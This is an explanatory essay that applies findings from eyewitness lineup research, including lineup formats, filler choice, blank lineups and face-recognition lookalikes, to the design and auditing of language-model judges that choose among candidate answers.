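To separate the effects of memory from those of format, Kaesler and colleagues fitted one model to simultaneous lineups and another to sequential lineups that stop at the first yes. They used data from 22 older studies, their own online experiment, and eight studies published since 2011. In these models, a higher criterion means a more cautious witness.

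| Data | Witnesses | Discriminability: together / one at a time | Criterion: together / one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older studies | 3,871 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 1.24 / 1.61 |
| New experiment | 589 | 1.83 / 1.89 | 1.16 / 1.41 |
| Recent studies | 6,453 | 1.23 / 1.02 | 1.09 / 1.09 |

None of the differences in discriminability was statistically significant. Sequential witnesses were clearly more cautious in the first two datasets but not in the third. Across all 10,913 witnesses, the average difference in discriminability was 0.09 in favour of simultaneous lineups. The middle 90% of individual estimates ranged from −0.56 to 0.77, which helps explain how each side kept finding support.

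In the new experiment, when the culprit was absent, 57% of witnesses picked someone from a simultaneous lineup and 43% from a sequential one. When he was present, 71% identified him in a simultaneous lineup and 58% in a sequential one. The sequential format therefore prevented about 14 wrong picks per 100 lineups without the culprit and lost about 13 correct ones per 100 lineups with him.

These results apply only to sequential lineups that stop at the first yes. British police show witnesses a set of nine short videos twice before asking for a decision. Kaesler and colleagues describe two experiments on this kind of sequential viewing, only one of which found that it reduced discriminability.

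### Does comparison help witnesses ignore what the faces share?

John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed an explanation, diagnostic feature detection, for why simultaneous lineups might be better. If the witness described a man with a dark beard, the police will choose fillers with dark beards, so the beard doesn't help identify the culprit. A witness who sees all six men together can notice this and concentrate on features that differ, such as the eyes.

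A small calculation shows why ignoring the beard would help. Suppose the witness judges how well the beard and the eyes match memory, each with an independent random error of one standard deviation. On average, everyone's beard matches equally well, but the culprit's eyes match one standard deviation better than an innocent man's. Using the eyes alone gives a d' of 1. Adding the beard judgment leaves the gap at 1 but increases the error to √2, so d' falls to 0.71.

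Some experiments support the theory. In one by Melissa Colloff and John Wixted, which Kaesler and colleagues discuss, witnesses judged a single suspect, who appeared either alone or beside five fillers they were not allowed to pick. Seeing the fillers helped them tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Kaesler and colleagues still found no clear overall advantage for simultaneous lineups. They suggest that other effects may cancel out any benefit from comparison, since a witness choosing among six faces also has more chances to confuse the culprit with somebody else.

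Pennekamp and colleagues tested directly whether people notice and discount shared features by tracking the eyes of 100 people as they viewed lineups. They edited some lineups so that all six faces had the culprit's nose, eyes or mouth. In control lineups, they pasted each person's own feature back onto the same face. If people discounted the shared feature, they should have spent less time looking at it, but they did not. Looking more at the other features did not predict accuracy either. People were more accurate when a feature was shared, perhaps because it looked most natural on the face it came from.

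People may still do the weighting in memory, without changing where they look. The experiment also can't show whether comparison helps people reject a lineup, because every lineup contained the right face and participants had to pick one.

For a model judge, ignoring what the candidates share could be harmful. If six solutions to a problem all make the same unjustified assumption, that assumption doesn't help the judge choose among them, but it is the reason to reject all six. A filler's beard is uninformative because the police chose it to match, whereas answers from one model may share an assumption because the model keeps making the same mistake. Whether comparison makes judges overlook shared mistakes is an open question. An auditor could test this by adding an answer without the mistake and checking whether the judge rates the others differently.

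### Choosing the best match before deciding whether it is him

The elimination lineup, which Joanna Pozzulo and Rod Lindsay designed for children in 1999, splits the witness's task in two. The witness first sees all the photographs and picks the person who looks most like the culprit. The officer then removes the other photographs, tells the witness that the person chosen may or may not be the culprit, and asks for a yes or no.

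An experiment with about 270 students who watched a filmed theft compared the elimination procedure with three others. When the thief was absent, 77% of the elimination group correctly rejected the lineup, compared with 59% for sequential lineups and 46% for ordinary simultaneous ones. When he was present, 80% of the elimination group chose him as the best match, but only 46% then said he was the thief. The published ratios imply that about 65% identified him from a simultaneous lineup.

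For every 100 lineups of each kind, the elimination procedure therefore prevented about 31 wrong picks and lost about 19 correct ones. That tradeoff would be good for many judges. But each condition had only about 35 students, so the true figures could be very different. The drop from 80% to 46% is another reason for caution. The second question may have made students think their first answer was wrong.

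In a paired-comparison lineup, by contrast, witnesses never make an absolute decision. In Gepshtein, Wang and colleagues (2020), *A perceptual scaling approach to eyewitness identification*, witnesses saw every possible pair of six faces three times, for 45 trials in all, and each time picked the face more like the culprit. A face's score is the number of times it was picked divided by three, so it ranges from 0 to 5.

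These scores contain more information than a single pick. Of 62 witnesses who saw a lineup with the culprit, 20 ranked him first. Even among the 37 who ranked someone else first, he had the highest average score, because many ranked him second. The procedure also measures consistency, since witnesses with a clear memory should give the same answer each time they see the same pair.

But witnesses comparing faces in pairs have no natural way to say that the culprit is absent. Gepshtein and colleagues counted a lineup as rejected if two or more faces tied for first place, which happened with 8% of the witnesses who saw the culprit. But a tie doesn't mean that none of those faces is the culprit's. The six scores always add up to 15, whether or not the culprit is there, so they average 2.5 and at least one face must score that much. A witness who consistently prefers one innocent lookalike can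 give him a perfect 5. The researchers hope to separate culprits from innocent suspects by applying a statistical cut-off to the scores, but a cut-off on relative scores can't rule him out, and Bradley-Terry reward models have the same limitation.

### What comparison recovers in model judges

The most direct comparison of the two formats on a model is Landesberg's two-answer test, mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs both ways. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately, it used only about 20 different scores, so 60% of the pairs tied. It declared a tie in only 4% of pairs when it saw both answers together.

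A judge could avoid ties by choosing without a real basis, so it matters whether the new choices were right. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score when it rated them separately, although the reference labels favoured one. When it compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 98% of these pairs and agreed with the labels 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 66% for the smallest differences in quality to 94% for the largest. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores didn't show.

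The advantage of comparison is less certain with more candidates. In a test with four answers per prompt, combining the available comparisons captured 51% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 21% for separate scores. But hardly any prompts had comparisons for all six pairs. When Landesberg ran every pair and accounted for the tokens used, comparison did worse than separate scoring for both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Comparing every pair of four answers takes six calls instead of four, and the difference grows with the number of answers.

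A better judge may benefit less from comparing candidates. On a smaller sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible improvement when it scored candidates separately. Developers should therefore test both formats on their own judge, with the number of candidates they plan to use.

### Preferences between answers that are equally good or bad

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, is more sceptical about comparisons. Two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of deliberately close answers 50 times each and scored each answer alone 50 times. On average, 13.6% of comparisons disagreed with the pair's majority verdict, and for eight pairs more than a fifth did. Yet the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

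Yagubyan concludes that comparison can produce a winner even when the answers differ little or not at all. Landesberg's results suggest that the scores may instead have been too coarse to show real differences. Most of the answers scored above 9, leaving little room to separate them. Without independent labels for which answer was better, Yagubyan's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a single comparison of close answers is unreliable. On average, it took 11 repeats for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

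Repeating the comparison makes the verdict more stable but not necessarily more correct. If a judge prefers one wrong answer to another in 70% of runs, more runs will only confirm that preference.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) studied comparisons in which both answers were often wrong. They took questions with known answers from five benchmarks, collected answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark, and had a judge compare pairs of answers without seeing the key. They ranked the models from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. In almost 60% of the answer pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong. Even so, on four of the five benchmarks, the judge-based ranking ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from the ranking by accuracy.

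Comparison helped most when the judge was weak. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the ranking from comparisons put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, versus 38% when the same judge marked each answer as correct or incorrect. A judge that can't determine whether an answer is right may still identify which of two answers looks more likely to be right.

The pairs with two right or two wrong answers were also informative, because the more accurate model tended to win them. Remeli and Hardt traced part of the judge's preference to what they call echo, repetition after the final answer, which is a matter of presentation rather than correctness. Echo, style and a judge's preference for answers from its own family of models all did little harm to the rankings.

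Errors in individual comparisons matter less when ranking models than when choosing one answer, because a ranking averages thousands of comparisons. A user who receives the winner of a single set doesn't benefit from that averaging. If all the candidates are wrong, a preference that would help rank the models only determines which wrong answer the user sees. Remeli and Hardt point out that the ranking also doesn't show how often even the best model is right.

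Hawon Jeong and colleagues found in *The Comparative Trap* (2025) that comparison amplifies judges' biases. As Landesberg notes, the effect depends on the task and the wording of the prompt. One likely reason comparison amplifies bias is that a slight bias toward longer answers may disappear when two scores are rounded to the same number, but can decide the outcome when the judge must pick a winner. Comparison makes a judge more sensitive to small differences of every kind, including those unrelated to correctness. This matters most when no answer is correct, because correctness can't settle the choice.

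### Why the first candidate has an advantage

The order of the candidates also affects the choice. In *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection*, Mayer, Bell and colleagues (2024) showed more than 5,000 people a video of four men attacking another man, followed by a six-person lineup for each attacker. About half saw the faces together in a row, and the others saw them one at a time. The researchers randomised the position of every face.

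They then used a statistical model to separate recognition from guessing. Witnesses recognised the culprit equally well in every position, but when they guessed, they favoured the first face in both formats. In the raw counts from target-absent lineups, the first face received 21% of the wrong picks when the faces appeared together and 22% when they appeared one at a time, compared with the 17% expected if position made no difference.

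The model also estimated that witnesses positively detected the culprit's absence 2% of the time in simultaneous lineups and 0% in sequential ones. By this account, nearly everyone who correctly rejected a lineup had declined to guess. Position therefore matters more when the culprit is missing, since there is nobody to recognise and every pick is a guess.

Sequential presentation didn't stop witnesses from accepting several people either. Mayer and colleagues let them continue after saying yes, and about 40% of the sequential lineups received more than one yes. The analysis excluded those lineups, so its results describe only the witnesses who picked one person or nobody. A judge that checks answers separately may likewise accept several that contradict each other, which would be a useful sign that its standard is too low.

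Language models can also favour an answer for its position, although Yagubyan's evidence is hard to interpret. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A, described as the one shown first, in 72% of the pairs, but also reports randomising the order across repeats. If A was the same answer in every repeat, the judge may have preferred it for its content. GPT-4.1-mini preferred A in 59% of the pairs, which chance could easily explain.

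### What swapping the order corrects

The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge gives a fixed advantage to whichever answer comes first, each answer gets it once, so neither benefits overall. Some developers also require the same answer to win both times and treat anything else as a tie.

Under that rule, agreement after swapping is weak evidence of a real difference. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge picks whichever is shown first 72% of the time. If the two runs are independent, the same answer wins both with probability 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 40%. A judge with no position bias that picks at random would choose the same answer twice 50% of the time.

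Disagreement is equally ambiguous. If a judge departs from its usual verdict in 13.6% of runs, which is Yagubyan's average, two runs with the answers in the same order could disagree up to about 23% of the time. To measure position bias, an auditor needs to compare how often verdicts differ after the order is swapped with how often they differ between identical runs.

Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't remove biases that depend on the answers themselves, such as a bias toward longer answers or toward answers with an echo. It doesn't provide a reject option either, so one of two wrong answers can still win both times.

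With more than two candidates, reversing the list isn't enough, because the ones in the middle barely move. Six candidates need at least six orders for each to appear once in every position. Rotating the list does this but mostly keeps the same neighbours together, so random orders are better if a candidate's neighbours might affect how the judge evaluates it.

### Comparing first, then checking the winner

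The elimination lineup suggests a two-stage design for model judges. First, the judge compares the candidates and picks the best one. Then a fresh run, given only the question and that answer, checks whether the answer meets a fixed standard. If the answer fails, the system returns nothing. Comparison works best for ranking candidates but lacks a reject option, which the second stage adds.

The prompt for the second run shouldn't reveal that the answer has already won. "This was the best of six" might make the model more lenient, and "Are you sure?" might affect it as the second question seems to have affected the students. The prompt should use the same wording for every answer, including answers that never went through the first stage.

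Checking only the winner may be less safe than checking one random answer, because the first stage tends to select the most convincing wrong answer, which may also be the one most likely to pass the check. The table shows an example with six candidates, in which a wrong answer passes the check 5% of the time and a right one 90%. When a right answer is present, it wins the comparison 80% of the time. The table also shows the reverse order, in which the judge checks every answer and then compares those that pass.

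| | Compare, then check the winner | Check all, then compare |
|---|---|---|
| No right answer: returns a wrong one | 5% to 26% | 26% |
| One right answer: returns it | 72% | Up to 90% |

The lower figure, 5%, applies if winning the comparison is unrelated to passing the check. The upper figure, 26%, applies if the comparison always favours an answer that would pass and the six answers pass or fail independently. The 72% is 0.8 × 0.9, and it would be higher if right answers that win are also more likely to pass. Comparing first probably prevents more false acceptances, but it loses more right answers than checking first. It needs only one check, but comparing every pair of six candidates takes 15 calls, or 30 if each pair is shown in both orders.

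The two-stage design adds nothing if both stages rely on the same impression of each answer, because picking the highest score and then testing it against a cut-off is the rule Kaesler and colleagues used to model simultaneous lineups. The second stage has to bring in new evidence, for example by solving the problem independently or running the code.

Researchers have tested both stages together on witnesses, but no published experiment seems to have tested them together on model judges when no candidate is correct. The evidence for the first stage is fairly good with two candidates and mixed with four. The second stage is more worrying. Remeli and Hardt's weak judge ranked models much better by comparing answers than by marking them one at a time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o accepted about a quarter of the wrong exam options when it saw each one alone. When a judge can't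 solve a question, it may pick the best candidate but still be poor at telling whether that candidate is correct.

Colloff and Wixted's experiment suggests a variation in which the second run also includes the losing answers, but not as options. The losing answers might reveal a step that the leading answer skipped, but they might also make a mistake they share with the leading answer look normal, so a developer should compare this version with the plain one before using it.

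The removal test can show which stage is failing. For sets that contain a right answer, the auditor should record whether the right answer lost the comparison or won it and then failed the check. A better comparison method would help with only the first problem. For sets without a right answer, the auditor should run the check on both the winner and a randomly chosen loser. If winners pass much more often, the developer should set the standard using winners from target-absent sets, because a standard based on ordinary wrong answers will be too lenient for those that win the comparison.

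## Composing the candidate set and planting known wrong answers

Police choose the fillers in a lineup, but a best-of-N set has none unless someone adds them. A developer can plant answers known to be wrong among the generated ones and count how often the judge picks them. That count is informative only if the judge is about as likely to pick a planted answer as one of the generator's own mistakes. Psychologists have argued for decades about the equivalent problem of how plausible lineup fillers should be.

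### What fillers do

In 1986, a woman identified Leonard Callace in a lineup as her attacker. She had described a man with reddish-blonde, afro-style hair and a full beard. Callace had straight hair and a full beard, while the five fillers had only moustaches. They gave him little protection because the beard alone was enough to single him out. He spent six years in prison before DNA evidence showed he was not the attacker, as Colloff, Wade and Strange recount in *Unfair lineups don't just make witnesses choose more often*.

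A model in Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions*, shows what fillers contribute. When the culprit is absent, a witness notices this with probability dA. Otherwise, the witness picks the suspect because he stands out, with probability b, or guesses among all n people, with probability g. The chance of picking the innocent suspect is

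(1 − dA) × [b + (1 − b) × g/n].

Suppose no witness notices that the culprit is absent and 40% are willing to guess. In a fair lineup of six, where b is 0, the innocent suspect's risk of being picked is 0.4/6, or about 7%. If 30% of witnesses pick him because he stands out, his risk rises to about 35%, and adding fillers cannot bring it below 30%.

Fillers also expose unreliable witnesses, because picking one is a good reason to doubt a witness's memory of the culprit.

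### Matching the description or matching the suspect

The police can choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit, or fillers who look like the suspect. Gary Wells and others have long recommended matching the description, because fillers who resemble a guilty suspect too closely make him hard to pick out. In *Lineup fairness*, Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods with 1,965 people who had watched a video of a man stealing a purse. Assistants who had never seen the thief chose one pool of fillers from a description of him as a tall white man of 20 to 30 with short hair and stubble. Assistants chose the other pool from his photograph. For the lineups without the thief, the researchers used two innocent suspects and matched fillers to each.

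| | Fillers match the description | Fillers match the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief present** | | |
| Picks him | 57% | 38% |
| Picks a filler | 19% | 45% |
| Picks nobody | 23% | 17% |
| **Thief absent** | | |
| Picks the innocent suspect | 21% | 16% |
| Picks a filler | 36% | 38% |
| Picks nobody | 43% | 46% |

Matching fillers to the suspect instead of to the description reduced correct identifications by 19 per 100 lineups and prevented only about 5 identifications of an innocent suspect. If only picks of the suspect count, d' is about 0.99 for description-matched lineups and 0.67 for suspect-matched ones.

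The result reverses if any pick counts as a detection. By that measure, d' is 0.55 for description-matched lineups and 0.85 for suspect-matched ones, because so many witnesses picked someone else from a lineup that included the thief. For the same reason, a developer who changes the composition of a candidate set needs to count both correct picks and all picks.

One lineup in this experiment suggests that indirect tests of fairness can mislead. Carlson and colleagues had 28 students read the description and pick whoever fitted it best, a standard check that the suspect doesn't stand out. Of the four description-matched lineups without the thief, the one that scored as fairest also had the innocent suspect picked most often. People picked him 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the same man among other fillers, and the researchers could not explain why.

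For a planted answer, the equivalent of the witness's description is what the question visibly asks for. If the question asks for a proof, the planted answer should be a proof of ordinary length that reaches the required conclusion. Copying a candidate and changing one digit is closer to matching fillers to the suspect. If that candidate is correct, the judge has to distinguish it from a nearly identical copy, and will probably sometimes pick the copy when it would otherwise have picked the correct answer.

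### How similar, and how many

McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, varied similarity more finely. They used a computer to measure the faces in 82,028 police photographs and chose fillers at four distances from each suspect. At each distance, 1,218 lineups included the culprit and 1,218 did not. As the fillers went from most to least similar, picks of the innocent suspect rose from 48 to 95, and picks of the culprit from 895 to 974.

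McKinley and Peterson found that filler similarity made no reliable difference to discrimination, although they had predicted that dissimilar fillers would improve it. The most similar fillers did slightly better than the rest. Participants saw the same photograph of the culprit in the lineup as in the study phase, which makes recognition unusually easy, so similarity may matter more for real witnesses. Other experiments favour dissimilar fillers, provided everyone in the lineup fits the description, but Pennekamp and colleagues note that the best level of similarity is still an open question.

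Fillers can also change how strict a witness is. In experiments with computer-drawn faces, *The Effect of Lineup Member Similarity on Recognition Accuracy* found more picks and more false alarms when the fillers looked unlike the culprit. It attributes this to people lowering their criterion when a lineup looks easy. McKinley and Peterson's totals don't fit this well, because when the culprit was absent, people picked somebody 317 times with the least similar fillers and 355 times with the most similar. The effect is still worth checking for in a judge, since absurd planted answers might make a mediocre generated answer look acceptable.

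The number of fillers involves another trade-off. American lineups usually have five, British ones eight and German ones at least seven. Menne and colleagues compared lineups of three and six people in one experiment, and of two and five in another. In both, participants detected the culprit better in the smaller lineups and guessed more in the larger ones. Larger lineups still protected innocent suspects better, because the extra guesses were spread over more lineup members.

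Suppose 30% of witnesses guess in a lineup of three and 40% guess in a lineup of six. If the guesses are spread evenly, the innocent suspect's risk of being picked falls from 10% to about 7%, although witnesses make more mistakes. A larger set gives no such protection to users of a judge that chooses among generated answers, who would receive 40 wrong answers per 100 sets instead of 30.

### Better discrimination or absorbed errors?

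Lineups give better results than showups, in which the police present the suspect alone. Wells and his colleagues attribute this to filler siphoning: fillers draw more picks away from innocent suspects than from guilty ones, because a guilty suspect usually matches the witness's memory better. On this account, lineups help because many mistaken picks fall on fillers, whom the police already know to be innocent, and not because witnesses get better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

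Colloff and Wixted, in *Why are lineups better than showups?*, argue instead that seeing similar faces together improves accuracy. Their experiment described earlier is good evidence for this because nobody was allowed to pick the fillers, so the fillers couldn't absorb any errors.

In *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017) tested whether siphoning alone could produce the advantage of lineups over showups. They used WITNESS, the simulation described earlier, with a purely absolute rule, so the simulated witnesses gained nothing from comparing features. When innocent people shared 30% of the culprit's features, showups did as well as lineups of 3, 6 or 12. When they shared 75%, lineups did better than showups, but lineups of 12 did no better than lineups of 3. The advantage was also too small to match real experiments. Letting the criterion vary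 brought the simulation closer to the data, but mainly by making showups worse.

More fillers did help in one situation, when the innocent suspect resembled the culprit more than the fillers did but the fillers were still strong competitors. This is the most likely situation when a wrong answer has already been selected by score.

Planting wrong answers can help whichever side is right. If the judge picks a planted answer, the system can detect the error and return nothing. An error absorbed this way never reaches the user, even if the judge's discrimination hasn't improved.

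### When every member is a suspect

In 1986, Gary Wells and John Turtle analysed lineups in which every member is a suspect, which some police departments used. They objected mainly that no pick from such a lineup can be recognised as wrong. A witness who guesses always incriminates a suspect, so these lineups are much more likely to produce a false identification than lineups with a single suspect. Ordinary best-of-N sets have the same form, because none of their answers is known in advance to be wrong.

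All-suspect lineups do have a possible advantage, because six suspects are more likely than one to include the culprit. Suppose a single suspect is guilty 20% of the time, while a group of six suspects includes the culprit 90% of the time. Based on the online witnesses in the first section's table, a pick of the single suspect would be right about 70% of the time, and a pick from the all-suspect lineup about 77%. If both kinds of lineup included the culprit half the time, the figures would be 91% and 54%.

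Adding candidates to a best-of-N set has the same mixed effect, since extra answers to a very hard question are mostly extra suspects.

For real cases, Wells and Turtle recommended either mixing people known to be innocent into the lineup or showing the witness a lineup made only of fillers before the real one. For a language-model judge, the first option means planting known wrong answers among the candidates.

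### A set made only of wrong answers

Wells had tested such a blank lineup on students who saw what they believed was a real theft of a video game. Ninety-six of them saw a blank lineup first, with a warning that the thief might be absent, and then an ordinary lineup under the same instructions. Another 96 saw only the ordinary lineup. Students who rejected the blank lineup made fewer false identifications on the ordinary lineup than students who had picked someone from the blank one, and fewer than students who saw only the ordinary lineup.

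Palmer, Brewer and Weber (2012), in *The information gained from witnesses' responses to an initial "blank" lineup*, investigated why. When they made 200 witnesses choose someone, those who had picked from the blank lineup had poorer memories of the culprit on average. But in two other studies with 303 witnesses, people who had picked from the blank lineup were more likely to reject the next one. Having already chosen someone seems to have affected their second decision, so the test itself caused part of the difference.

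How well a blank lineup screens witnesses also depends on the instructions. Kucina, Sauer and colleagues (2020), in *Refining the blank lineup procedure*, tested 462 people about a week after a simulated crime. Rejecting the blank lineup predicted accuracy for people who had been told to expect a series of lineups, but not for those who expected exactly two or had no information about the number.

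A model judge avoids some of these difficulties because the developer can run it on a blank set and on the real candidates in separate sessions, so that neither choice influences the other. Both sessions should use the same prompt and reject option, and the blank set should contain only wrong answers to the same question. A judge that picks one of these wrong answers is probably poor at judging answers to that question, so its choice from the real set deserves less trust.

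Here is an invented example, in which half the real sets contain a right answer.

| Response to the blank set | Right answer present: picks it / picks a wrong one | No right answer: picks a wrong one | Share of picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects it | 80% / 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Picks from it | 60% / 20% | 50% | 46% |

The system might return the judge's choice in the first case and ask for a further check in the second. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on model judges. It needs an extra run per question, so it is worthwhile only if the two groups differ on questions with an answer key.

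The procedure also needs wrong answers to questions whose right answers are unknown. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. A program can confirm that a proposed value doesn't satisfy an equation, or that a piece of code fails a test it should pass. For longer arguments, the developer can change one step into a false statement, carry the change through to the conclusion, and have a person or a program confirm that the step is false. The conclusion may still happen to be true, so the judge's instructions must require sound reasoning. For essays and advice, asking people may be the only way to be sure that an answer is unacceptable.

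### What picks of planted answers can estimate

Planted answers can go into the real set as well. Suppose a developer adds two to each of 1,000 sets, and the judge picks a planted answer 90 times. There were 2,000 planted answers, so the judge picked each with a probability of 90/2,000, or 4.5%. If each set also contains three wrong generated answers and they are equally tempting, the expected number of false acceptances is

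1,000 × 3 × 0.045 = 135.

If the sets are independent, chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about 27 either way. The developer has also caught the 90 picks of planted answers. If the planted answers are later removed, in the worst case all of those picks would move to wrong generated answers, raising false acceptances to 225. The removal test suggests that many would move to another wrong answer instead of becoming rejections.

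Nobody knows how many of the generated answers to live questions are wrong. The developer can estimate the average by grading a sample, but an average can be badly misleading when easy and hard questions are mixed. The next table keeps the same totals and divides the sets into two groups.

| | 500 easy sets | 500 hard sets | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong generated answers per set | 1 | 5 | 3 on average |
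| Chance of picking each planted answer | 1% | 8% | 4.5% on average |
| Picks of planted answers | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Expected false acceptances | 5 | 200 | 205 |

The developer still sees 90 picks and an average of three wrong answers, but the true expected number of false acceptances is 205, not 135. Hard questions produce more wrong answers, and the judge is also more likely to pick any given one of them. The developer should therefore do the calculation separately for groups of questions of similar difficulty, then add the results.

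### When the planted answers are less tempting

The calculation assumes that both kinds of wrong answer are picked equally often. Menne and colleagues criticise a similar practice in lineup research, dividing false picks equally among the lineup members, because it underestimates the danger to a suspect who stands out.

McKinley and Peterson's lineups had both fillers and a designated innocent suspect, so we can use their data to gauge how large the error might be. The average number of picks per filler is the estimate of how often people would pick the innocent suspect.

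| Fillers' similarity to the suspect | Estimate from the fillers | Actual picks of the innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|
| High | 61 | 48 |
| Medium–high | 61 | 59 |
| Medium–low | 64 | 73 |
| Low | 44 | 95 |

The estimate is nearly perfect for fillers of medium–high similarity and too high for the most similar ones. For the least similar, it accounts for fewer than half the false identifications, even though those fillers were the right age, sex and race. In the planting example, an error of the same size would mean about 290 false acceptances instead of the expected 135.

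Jones, Katzman and Kovera (2024), in *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias*, distinguish two sources of such errors. Some conditions make witnesses more willing to pick anyone, which spreads mistakes over the whole lineup, while others draw picks towards the suspect in particular. In their experiment, people identified Black suspects more often, whether guilty or innocent, when the fillers didn't share the suspect's type of facial features. Planted answers can measure a judge's general readiness to choose, but not a specific preference for generated answers. If the judge favours its own model family's style, for example, it will pick planted answers by human writers less often than equally wrong answers in that style.

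The planted answers should therefore be answers from the same generator to the same question, with an error added. The set should exclude the original answers, because the judge could find the altered step just by comparing the two versions. The planted answers should match the other candidates in length and formatting, and the order should be random so that no answer has a consistent advantage from coming first.

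Planted answers need to do more than look similar, as Carlson and colleagues' supposedly fair lineup shows, so the developer should measure how often the judge itself picks them. This requires a batch of questions with an answer key. The developer plants answers made in the usual way, runs the judge, and compares how often it picks each planted answer with how often it picks each wrong generated one. If the rates are 4.5% for planted answers and 6% for generated ones, the estimate of 135 should rise by a third, to 180. The correction applies only to that judge, generator and kind of question, so the developer needs a new one if any of them changes.

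Planting wrong answers may also harm the judge's choices, since witnesses detect the culprit less well in larger lineups. The developer can use the same graded questions to check whether the judge finds fewer right answers when planted ones are present. If it does, the developer can plant answers in a random tenth of sets, which still gives an estimate but catches far fewer errors. The software also needs a rule against returning planted answers to users.

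### Lookalikes from large databases

Police increasingly find suspects by comparing a surveillance camera image with a database of photographs. If the culprit isn't in the database, the search still returns whoever looks most like him. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of putting that person in a lineup.

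In one experiment, 104 students learned a man's face by sorting photographs, then looked for him in a lineup one minute later. Each did this for six men. In lineups without the man, a face-recognition program had supplied his closest lookalike from a collection of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. Each man's five fillers stayed the same and ranked 21st to 25th in similarity among the remaining candidates in the 5,000-photograph collection, so they were good matches but not the best available.

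| Photographs searched | Picks the lookalike | Picks a filler | Picks nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Using the largest collection more than doubled picks of the innocent lookalike, and correct rejections fell from about 60% to 37.5%. The fillers no longer gave a fair estimate of his risk of being picked, since he attracted 20.2% of the picks and each filler attracted about 8.5% on average.

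Argueta and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that larger collections make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. On a ten-point scale, average confidence in a wrong pick was 5.8 for the smallest collection, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. The difference between the smallest and the largest could easily be chance. Witnesses who picked someone when the right man was present averaged 7.5.

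The increase in picks is uncertain too. Only 104 lineups used the largest collection, so the true rate could be from about 12% to 28%. The photographs in that collection came from a later release of the database, and two of the six men in that phase were different. Going from 500 photographs to 5,000 made almost no difference. But real searches are far larger: the one that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs. With that many, a very close lookalike is likely even when the culprit is not among them.

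Selecting answers by score has much the same effect, because the winner is the answer that most resembles a correct one by the reward model's measure. If the scores of 32 wrong answers are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be about 2.1 standard deviations above the average. This creates another problem for planting, because an ordinary wrong answer is a poor match for the highest scorer of 32.

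Planted answers therefore have to go through the same selection. If the system passes the five highest-scoring answers out of 32 to the judge, the developer should make many flawed answers, score them with the same reward model and plant only those that score as high as the five. Planting answers that have not gone through this selection would repeat the mistake of pairing a lookalike from 24,000 photographs with fillers from further down a shorter list.

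An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police from holding a lineup for a suspect found by face recognition unless other evidence also points to that person. The reasoning is that the suspect is in the lineup because of a resemblance to the culprit, so a witness who notices the resemblance adds little evidence. Similarly, a judge adds little evidence if it responds to the same surface features as the reward model that selected the answer.

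### When wrong answers agree

Many systems treat agreement among candidates as evidence of correctness. The usual method, self-consistency, generates several answers and returns the most common one. It works well if a model's wrong answers differ from one another, because each then gets few votes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how much a model's wrong answers differ with and without lengthy reasoning before the answer.

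Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones usually mix in differences of size and training. Althoubi avoided this by using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can run with reasoning on or off. Each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, drawn at random, were the same. If a problem has n wrong answers and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, that chance is

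C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If three of five wrong answers are 12, one is 15 and one is 20, C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3.

Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes on five benchmarks. For the larger model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49, and the number of distinct answers fell from 542 to 334. With reasoning, fewer problems have any wrong answers, and those that do are harder. This alone could have raised C, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and C rose in all nine.

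The effect on agreement as evidence can be worked out for a single question. If the model answers correctly with probability p, and right answers always match, two independent answers that agree are right with probability

p² / [p² + (1 − p)² × C].

| Chance that one answer is right | Two agree, C = 0.30 | Two agree, C = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 82% |
| 30% | 38% | 27% |

On the easier question, agreement is still good evidence at either value of C. On the harder question, at the higher value of C, two matching answers are less likely to be right than a single answer, because wrong answers match more often than right ones appear. Applying an average C to one question is rough, and reasoning usually raises p as well. If a set has no right answer, any agreement is between wrong answers.

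Althoubi found little harm to voting as a whole. Reasoning cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%, leaving far fewer where coinciding errors could change the result. None of seven ways of weighting votes by confidence reliably improved on a plain majority in any of 280 tests. The effect on C was measured on two sizes of one model family, both much weaker than the best current models, so the numbers will differ for other models.

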